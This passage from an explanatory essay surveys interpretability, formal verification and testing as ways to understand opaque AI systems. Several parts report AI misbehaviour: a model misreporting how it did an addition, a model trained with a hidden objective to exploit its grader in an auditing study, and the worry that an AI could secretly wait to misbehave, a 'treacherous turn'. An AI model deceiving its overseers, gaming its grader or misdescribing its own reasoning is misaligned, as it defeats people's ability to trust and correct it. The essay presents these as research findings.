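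Compact proofs can also settle disputes. Two groups of researchers had given different explanations of networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful bound on accuracy from either explanation, but then found structure that both groups had missed. For permutations of five objects, their new explanation gave a proof three times as fast as brute force, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The explanation is therefore probably good for those networks and incomplete for many others. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

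Researchers have so far written such proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate them for language models. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of many layers as a combination of a limited number of features, such as "this text mentions a dog". If the features explain a layer well, the error they leave there is small. A proof then has to follow the error from one layer to the next:

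error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the researchers obtained meaningful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model. A large part of the error came from features that act on the same unit at the same time. Training the crosscoder to avoid this made a big difference. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit in one layer, the improved version retained 63% of the performance of the full set of features, compared with 10% for the ordinary version.

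### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is trying to get round the problem of unexplained errors by replacing proofs with estimates that people can improve by argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls a method for producing such estimates a heuristic estimator. The estimator treats two quantities as unrelated until somebody presents an argument that they are related, then revises its estimate.

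For example, suppose that x, y and z are the results of three coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Unit p is on when x and y are both 1, and unit q is on when y and z are both 1. How often are both units on? Each is on a quarter of the time, so an estimator that presumes independence multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and answers 1/16. Someone then points out that both units need y to be 1. This happens half the time, and when it does, each unit is on with probability 1/2. The estimator therefore revises its answer to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is correct. If q needed y to be 0 instead, a similar argument would lower the estimate from 1/16 to 0. In general,

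E[pq] = E[p] × E[q] + Cov(p, q),

where E is the average and the covariance, Cov, measures how far p and q rise and fall together. The estimator takes the covariance to be zero until it has a reason not to.

Listing all eight possibilities is easier for three coins, but a circuit with a thousand inputs has about 10³⁰¹ possibilities. The estimator needs only one multiplication for each unit and a correction for each relationship that someone has noticed. It also handles small unexplained errors more sensibly than a proof does. If a hundred unrelated errors each have a size of 1, their total is typically about 10, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100.

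Such an estimate can be wrong, and people could skew it by pointing out only the relationships that push it the way they want. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem was therefore to find an estimator that accepts good arguments of this kind but not spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that future arguments will raise its estimate on balance, the estimate should already be higher.

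ARC hopes to use such estimators to notice when a network does something for an unusual reason. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu discussed how this might warn people of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that has behaved well suddenly stops doing so.

The approach depends on every network having an explanation to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is encouraged by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect there to be an explanation. ARC's 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

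A reversible circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. If the circuit behaved at random, it would be very surprising for no input ending in n zeros to give an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, more than a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of about one in 1,024 of giving such an output. One would expect about 1,024 cases, and the chance of none is about e^(−1024), or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet some circuits have no such input. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones.

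The no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice and meets two conditions:

- for every circuit with the surprising property, some short advice makes the program accept it,
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it does not have to be a proof, since the program may accept a few circuits that lack the property. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a certain kind of problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists believe that claim is false. ARC suspects that its own conjecture is true but impossible to prove from the usual axioms of mathematics. If someone refuted it, ARC might stop believing that neural networks can be explained in this sense.

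Even if the conjecture is true, people may not understand the explanations. ARC says it is looking for explanations that a computer can use to detect anomalies or estimate the risk of rare failures, not ones that humans can follow. It might therefore turn an opaque network into something close to a formal system without helping people understand it any better.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

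ARC's current goal is to match sampling, the usual practice of running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. This is easy for a single unit. Suppose a unit receives a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 samples would take far more work and typically be off by about 0.006.

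*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this calculation to whole networks with random weights. Its program starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each unit and how pairs of units vary together, without running any input through the network. Versions that use more computation also calculate how groups of three or four units vary together. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the program's mean squared error was around 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With two hidden layers, it was about a thousand times smaller. With eight, the version that used the most computation did worse than sampling.

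The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, which is the kind of evidence people would want about catastrophic failures. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, using about as much arithmetic as it takes to run 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

But the presumption of independence should work best in random networks, because their weights are unrelated. Training creates the relationships between weights that make a network useful. Wu and colleagues name trained networks as a key challenge for future work, and expect that an estimator will need a record of how training changed the weights. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs, such as a bell curve, and nobody has one for ordinary text. Finally, the method's advantage is in the number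 of arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

Critics have also questioned whether such explanations would uncover the most worrying failures. An estimator might learn to explain whatever makes a network perform well in training. An AI secretly waiting for a chance to misbehave might perform just as well as one that was not, so the explanation could omit its plan. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a sceptic saw no way to ensure that the explanation would include it. A participant who had rejoined ARC replied that the organisation had much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier, but was not sure that the sceptic would find them comforting. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director calls the whole programme "an ambitious bet".

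### Inside large language models

Commercial language models have far too many units for anyone to examine each one, and a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore use tools like the crosscoder to find features, then trace how one feature influences another.

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published such studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is in the low nineties, while another computes the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. This description was wrong, and nobody could have discovered that from the answer alone.

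These studies explain only part of what the models do. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only some of the mechanism. In a companion paper on a smaller model, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of each layer with features, and the altered model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar with activity inside GPT-4 in 2024, the altered model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. In the small story-writing model, the crosscoder recovered more than 90% of the performance at stake in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

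These percentages measure different things and do not add up to an overall score. Some also depend on the researchers' choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, cites a paper by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders which found that the usual scores for explanations of this kind are not robust. The score for the same explanation can change a good deal depending on, for example, whether researchers set the deleted parts to zero or to their average values.

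In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a simpler way to read a model's internal state. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, identifies the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change for a small increase in each number inside the model. The lens averages these effects over many contexts.

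As a simplified example, suppose the internal state consists of the two numbers 2 and 1. On average, raising the first number by one increases the score of the word "cat" by 0.5, and raising the second by one increases the score of "dog" by 3. The lens then gives "cat" a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and "dog" a score of 1 × 3 = 3. The higher score for "dog" suggests that the model is ready to mention a dog, even if the next word it writes is "the".

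Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts found in this way work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. In that theory, a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss the claim in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The commentary is not a fully independent check, because they had exchanged questions and answers with one of the researchers while the report was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. Outsiders can try the lens themselves. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and notes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

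For the question of formal understanding, the most important point about the theory is that it covers only part of the model's activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the rest to the brain processes that adjust our posture without our noticing. If this comparison is right, the lens shows what the model could put into words but not most of the computation that produces its behaviour. In the addition example, "95" would be easy to find with such a tool, but the two routes by which the model reached it might not be.

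### The ambitious and pragmatic camps

Researchers disagree about what to do with tools that explain so little of a large model. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the modular-addition network, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he and his colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models. They now prefer to pick a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps.

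Their own results had pushed them in this direction. Earlier that year they had used features to detect harmful requests to a language model, but a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, worked better and needed much less computation. Pragmatists also argue that time is short, and that a partial tool for current models is worth more than a complete theory of a model nobody uses anymore.

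The ambitious camp still wants to understand networks completely. Leo Gao made the case a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that real understanding is more likely to hold up when models change and that the field is making progress towards it. In a paper from the previous month, he and his colleagues had trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark, were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability, and people could follow them step by step. But such models take far more computation to train than ordinary ones, and they are another case of replacing a system instead of explaining it. ARC has similar ambitions for existing networks but does not require that people can follow the result.

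At the hospital, a pragmatist would train a probe to detect whether the scan network is relying on the old scanner's mark, then check the probe on scans with the mark erased. This might take a week and would probably work. An ambitious researcher would object, correctly, that the network may use other shortcuts nobody has thought to look for, and that only a full account of its workings would reveal them. But nobody has produced such an account for a network that does anything as difficult as reading scans.

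The best evidence so far that incomplete tools can find an unknown problem comes from an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, published in March 2025. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This supports the pragmatists, although the three successful teams also got clues from the training data without using interpretability, and all four teams knew there was something to find.

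## Proofs about neural networks and about what they produce

The compact proofs described above start from an explanation of how a network works, but most proofs about networks don't. Instead, a computer program takes the weights, a range of inputs and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the range or to find an input that violates it. The engineers may learn nothing about how the network works from the result.

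### Bounding a small network by hand

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and passes on

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

It is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Consider a network with one input x, two ReLUs and an output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x),
h₂ = ReLU(−x),
y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too high to prove the claim, because it allows both units to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

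Splitting the problem into cases makes the bound exact. If x is positive, only the first unit is active, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, only the second is active, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Once we know which units are active, the network is a linear formula, and the simplex method can find its exact maximum. But every unit can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

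Another method often makes splitting unnecessary. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. The straight lines give a tighter bound than the intervals because they preserve how each unit depends on the input. In a larger network, the slack in each line builds up from layer to layer. The best current programs therefore calculate these bounds first and split a unit into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

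### The collision-avoidance networks

In 2017, existing programs for verifying neural networks could handle perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method to handle much larger networks. The program temporarily allows a mismatch between a ReLU's input and output, repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

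They tried it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The developers found that 45 small networks could replace the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out bad advice at points between those tested, however many are run.

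| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead (two versions) | 42 for each | proved for all |
| Six properties, each about a single network | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 no answer |

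The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits. The number of splits was a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰ because each one usually determined the state of many other units. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

The 35 refutations in the second row were due to a fault in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, which turned out to be acceptable. The refutation in the last row revealed a real error in one network. After advising "weak left", the network should have either repeated that advice or reported that the aircraft was clear of conflict, but the program found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the planned fix was to retrain the network.

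Katz and colleagues acknowledged two limits. Their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its answers are not guaranteed to be correct. They had also proved only that the networks give particular advice in particular situations. They did not prove that aircraft following this advice avoid collisions, and left that question for later work.

### How far verification had got by 2026

Researchers have held a yearly competition for such programs since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 programs and 24 main sets of problems. The year before, eight teams competed on 16 main sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The collision-avoidance networks are now an easy case. Three programs answered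 all 186 questions about them, usually within a few seconds per question.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main competition (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as a collision-avoidance network. The 18 problems involving VGG-16 were to determine whether slight changes to an image, in anywhere from one pixel to all of them, could change the network's label. α,β-CROWN proved in all 18 cases that they could not.

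The 94% figure makes verification look easier than it is. Almost a third of the questions concern one sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. The teams also vote on which problems to include, and some proposers simplify the networks first so that the programs can handle them.

A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One set of 200 questions concerns two vision transformers, each with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, far smaller than the transformers used as large language models. α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of them. On networks that recognise traffic signs, it found counterexamples for 36 of 45 questions and proved none of the rest.

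Many of the proofs are also unchecked. The organisers test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a claimed proof unless another program finds a valid counterexample. The program ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers. It may be right, but the designers of that set had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that answered "proved" every time might also have got full marks. ACT gave wrong answers to ten other questions. SobolBox, which only searches for counterexamples by trying inputs, received credit for 204 "proofs" although its developer says such answers are unsound. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

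Rounding also remains a problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network rounds every result. For inputs very close to the limit, the answer can depend on the software that runs the network.

### NP-completeness and Rice's theorem

Even a perfect verification program would sometimes be slow. Finding out whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, like the SAT problem, and a small example shows why. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the clause "a or b or not c" corresponds to the expression

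1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

which equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network can add up such expressions for all m clauses of a formula. Its output reaches m exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause. (Additional units can make sure that inputs between 0 and 1 do not count.) A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every SAT problem, so it probably cannot exist.

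But this concerns only the worst case. Katz and colleagues expected verification, like SAT solving, to work reasonably well in practice, and the competition results largely support this. Engineers can also train a new network whose bounds stay tight, which makes it easier to verify than the old one.

Rice's theorem seems a more serious obstacle. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, the property might be that a program never prints the word "launch". For any program P, we can write another that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "launch". The new program has the property if and only if P runs for ever. An algorithm that could check the property for every program could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Turing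 had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones, such as the proof about quicksort's worst case. It therefore doesn't show that nobody could ever prove an AI system safe, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to think so. The theorem also doesn't apply to a ReLU network that processes each input once, because such a network always stops after a fixed number of steps, and going through all the cases eventually gives the answer.

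The theorem matters more for a network that runs in a loop with unlimited memory, such as a language model that writes and runs its own programs. But an operator could refuse to run any program without a proof of safety. This would exclude some safe programs, but the operator would not need a method that works for every program.

### What a proof leaves out

For image classifiers, people usually try to prove local robustness. A network is robust at an input x, for changes up to δ, if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by no more than δ in any coordinate. Katz and colleagues also proved that, for one input to a collision-avoidance network, changes of up to 0.025 never altered the advice, but they found a change of at most 0.05 that did.

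The hospital could in principle prove such a result about its scan network, for example that no change of up to 1/255 in each pixel's brightness alters the label of a particular scan. But the label could still be wrong, and the proof wouldn't cover a patient leaning slightly to one side, which changes many pixels by much more than that. The doctors want to know that the network never misses a tumour wider than three centimetres, but this can't be proved because nobody can define a tumour as a formula about pixels.

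One set of problems in the competition addresses this difficulty by using a network to generate images. Given a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, this network draws a vehicle at that distance ahead of the camera. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The property to check is that the estimate stays close to the input distance, which is easy to write down because it does not mention pixels. The two best programs settled 20 of the 21 questions of this kind. But these proofs apply to images generated by an opaque network, which may look different from a real road.

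### Whether people can check a specification

If everything depends on the specification, people have to be able to tell whether it is right. Researchers often claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, which describes what must happen and when, but none had tested them on anyone except the paper's own authors.

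They then ran a test with 62 people, most of whom had little experience of formal methods. The test used a version of capture the flag played on a small grid. A blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for blue's moves, such as "always stay away from red, and at some time reach the flag". (This specification is flawed because it does not require blue to bring the flag home.) For each one, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it. They learned the notation and answered practice questions first, and they earned more money for more correct answers.

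The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The participants leaned toward answering "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which are the dangerous ones to miss.

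Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, and neither did the length of the formulas. Participants who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better but were especially likely to be overconfident. Overall, participants were almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

The study does not show how well a team of specialists would do with proper tools. Only 13 participants called themselves familiar with formal methods, and nobody had software that could search for a losing plan. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students in a formal specification course interpreted between 63% and 89% of items correctly, depending on the task. But the specifications in the game had at most 49 symbols, and those for a real system would be far longer.

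### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for AI safety based on proofs is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in 2024. The AI itself can remain opaque, but the plan requires three other parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification determines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

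In an electricity grid, for example, the world model might describe the power lines and the range of possible demand. The specification might be that the chance of an overload in the next hour stays below one in a million. An AI would propose a plan for the grid, and a "gatekeeper" would block the plan unless it came with a proof that it meets the specification.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the proof limits the chance of harm to ε as long as the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability q, then

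chance of harm ≤ ε + q.

If ε is one in a million and q is 1%, the combined limit is about 1%. A stronger proof would hardly improve it, so the engineers should work on the model instead.

The competition includes a small example of such a model. A network steers a simulated quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors), and the task is to prove that it stays stable. The usual method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that falls at every step. For example, if each step halves the distance x from the target, V = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value. Such functions may be hard to find, but they are much easier to check. Two programs settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, to make verification easier, the designers had replaced the equations of flight with another small network that imitates them. The proofs don't establish how well it imitates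 them, and they don't account for wind.

Andrew Dickson developed this kind of objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that we shouldn't expect equally strong proofs about the physical world. In his view, the threats that worry people most are also too complex to model. Proving that a new molecule cannot harm anyone, for example, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists. Even a good model needs accurate data about the present state of the world, which is hard to collect and soon goes out of date. He doubted that AI would remove these obstacles before the dangers arrived.

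Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being complete. An engineer does not have to describe every atom of a bridge to show that it will carry a lorry. The engineer can instead assume that the steel is weaker and the lorry heavier than they probably are. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes research along these lines. The models are meant to cover both risks with known probabilities and uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability. While the system is running, a monitor would raise an alarm if anything happened that the model does not allow.

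These are good answers for an electricity grid, because engineers already model grids well and operators can switch to a safe backup. They are much weaker for Dickson's harder cases. An alarm is of little use if the first sign of a wrong model is an epidemic. A model that allows for everything a new molecule might do to the body would probably rule out nearly every new molecule, including useful medicines. No comparable model exists for the effects of a chatbot, which depend on what its readers believe and do.

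Ammann directs the largest public test of the idea, the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and should finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

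ARIA has since given up much of this plan. AI improved faster than the programme's founders expected, and Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The agency moved £18 million that it had reserved for training AI models into software tools for writing and checking proofs. By May 2026 it had allocated all the money for tools but not all of it for applications, where the first priority is cybersecurity. As part of its reasoning, ARIA (2025) said that results come faster in information technology and that an American military research programme had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software can be much more secure.

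The new plan is easier to defend against Dickson's objections, because a program's behaviour depends much less on unknown facts about the world, but it still faces the specification problem. Ammann expects that as machines produce more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme is developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases, and the capture the flag results suggest that people will need such tools.

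### Proofs written by opaque systems

ARIA's new plan relies on letting an opaque network write a proof or a program and then checking what it wrote, rather than proving something about the network itself. People already check the answers of SAT solvers in much the same way.

Proof assistants such as Lean extend this to mathematics in general. Every step of a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Users have to trust the kernel, but not the author of the proof. A language model may produce a hundred wrong proofs before a right one, but a kernel that works correctly rejects all the wrong ones.

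AI companies used this method to support major mathematical claims in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, came with a Lean proof of every result. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, also with a Lean proof. According to that proof, a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time.

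A much larger release followed on 6 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. The exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function and one related to the Hodge conjecture, two of the best-known topics in the release.

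Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) tallied the release's contents in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

The release thus contains two kinds of results. For the 42%, the kernel has checked the whole argument, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. But the Lean statement may not be the one mathematicians had asked about, and Leech and colleagues write that nobody had yet confirmed that it was. Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean's whole numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what its author intended. A theorem can also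 be empty because nothing satisfies all its assumptions. To find these mistakes, a mathematician has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

People have to check the other results by reading them, as mathematicians always have. OpenAI warns that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain problems. A plausible argument from a language model deserves no more trust than a stranger's, and there are hundreds to read. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company will add more Lean proofs as they become available, which would move results into the formally checked group.

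A checked proof supports a theorem, but not a company's account of how its model found it. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland discusses the claim that a single AI agent solved these problems at the first attempt. He says people should treat it as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Even a thousand correct proofs would not show how the model reasons or whether its next proof will be correct.

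The same method works for computer programs, except that somebody has to write the specification first. Mathematicians have usually agreed on how to state an open problem, but many programs have never had an exact description. Suppose a company asks an AI for a sorting program and requires a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to notice, but a similar one in a specification of several hundred lines may not be.

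AI can also write the programs that verify neural networks. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions without a recorded error. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes the code. Nobody has proved that Vibecheck is correct, but this would be unnecessary if it had to produce checkable proofs of its answers, as the organisers would like.

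An AI could write the software that reads a hospital scanner's files, together with a proof that the software never mixes up two patients' images. "The same patient" is easy to define because every file carries a patient number. Proving that a neural network recognises tumours in the scans would still require a definition of a tumour that a computer can apply to an image. A hospital with such a definition would have little need for the network, because it could use the definition to find tumours directly.

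## What tests and field trials can show about an opaque system

A hospital can test a network that looks for tumours in scans without formally defining a tumour, because biopsies later show which patients had one. Suppose engineers test the network on 300 scans of tumours wider than three centimetres and it catches every one. They can then calculate how often it might miss such a tumour, though they have not proved that it never will.

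### The rule of three

If the network misses a proportion p of these tumours, and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The engineers want the value of p at which such a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a network detects all 300 tumours in a test, its engineers can use what statisticians call the rule of three to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of such tumours. The true miss rate may be zero or 0.9%. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, they would need it to detect 30,000 such tumours without a miss.

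How much study a system needs depends on the failure rate that people can accept. Aviation regulators expect a critical system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines running day and night. In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, concluded that nobody can establish such "ultra-reliability" by testing software before use.

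Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has a 50% chance of running without failure for the next 1,000. For a 99% chance, it must already have run without failure for 99 times as long as the period ahead.

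Aircraft makers meet the standard by adding other evidence, such as analysis of how each part can fail, and by installing backups. If three units each fail on one flight in a thousand, and they fail independently, all three will fail on one flight in a billion. Separately written versions of a program often don't fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

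The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Three hundred scans of ten patients provide little more evidence than ten trials. The system must also stay the same throughout the test. If the engineers retrain the network halfway through, each version has been tested on only half the trials. Finally, the tests must resemble real use. If every scan came from the old scanner, the 1% limit does not apply to the new one.

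### Driverless cars

American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

However, Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Such crashes count regardless of fault, because the human rate includes them too. One death raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to report fatal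 crashes separately.

Measuring the death rate accurately would take much longer. A count of N rare events typically varies by chance by about √N, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8 billion miles, or 40 years at Waymo's recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, and even longer if the fleet is safer than human drivers.

Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is better.

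| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even the 95% upper limit, 7.75/n, is about a seventh of the human rate.

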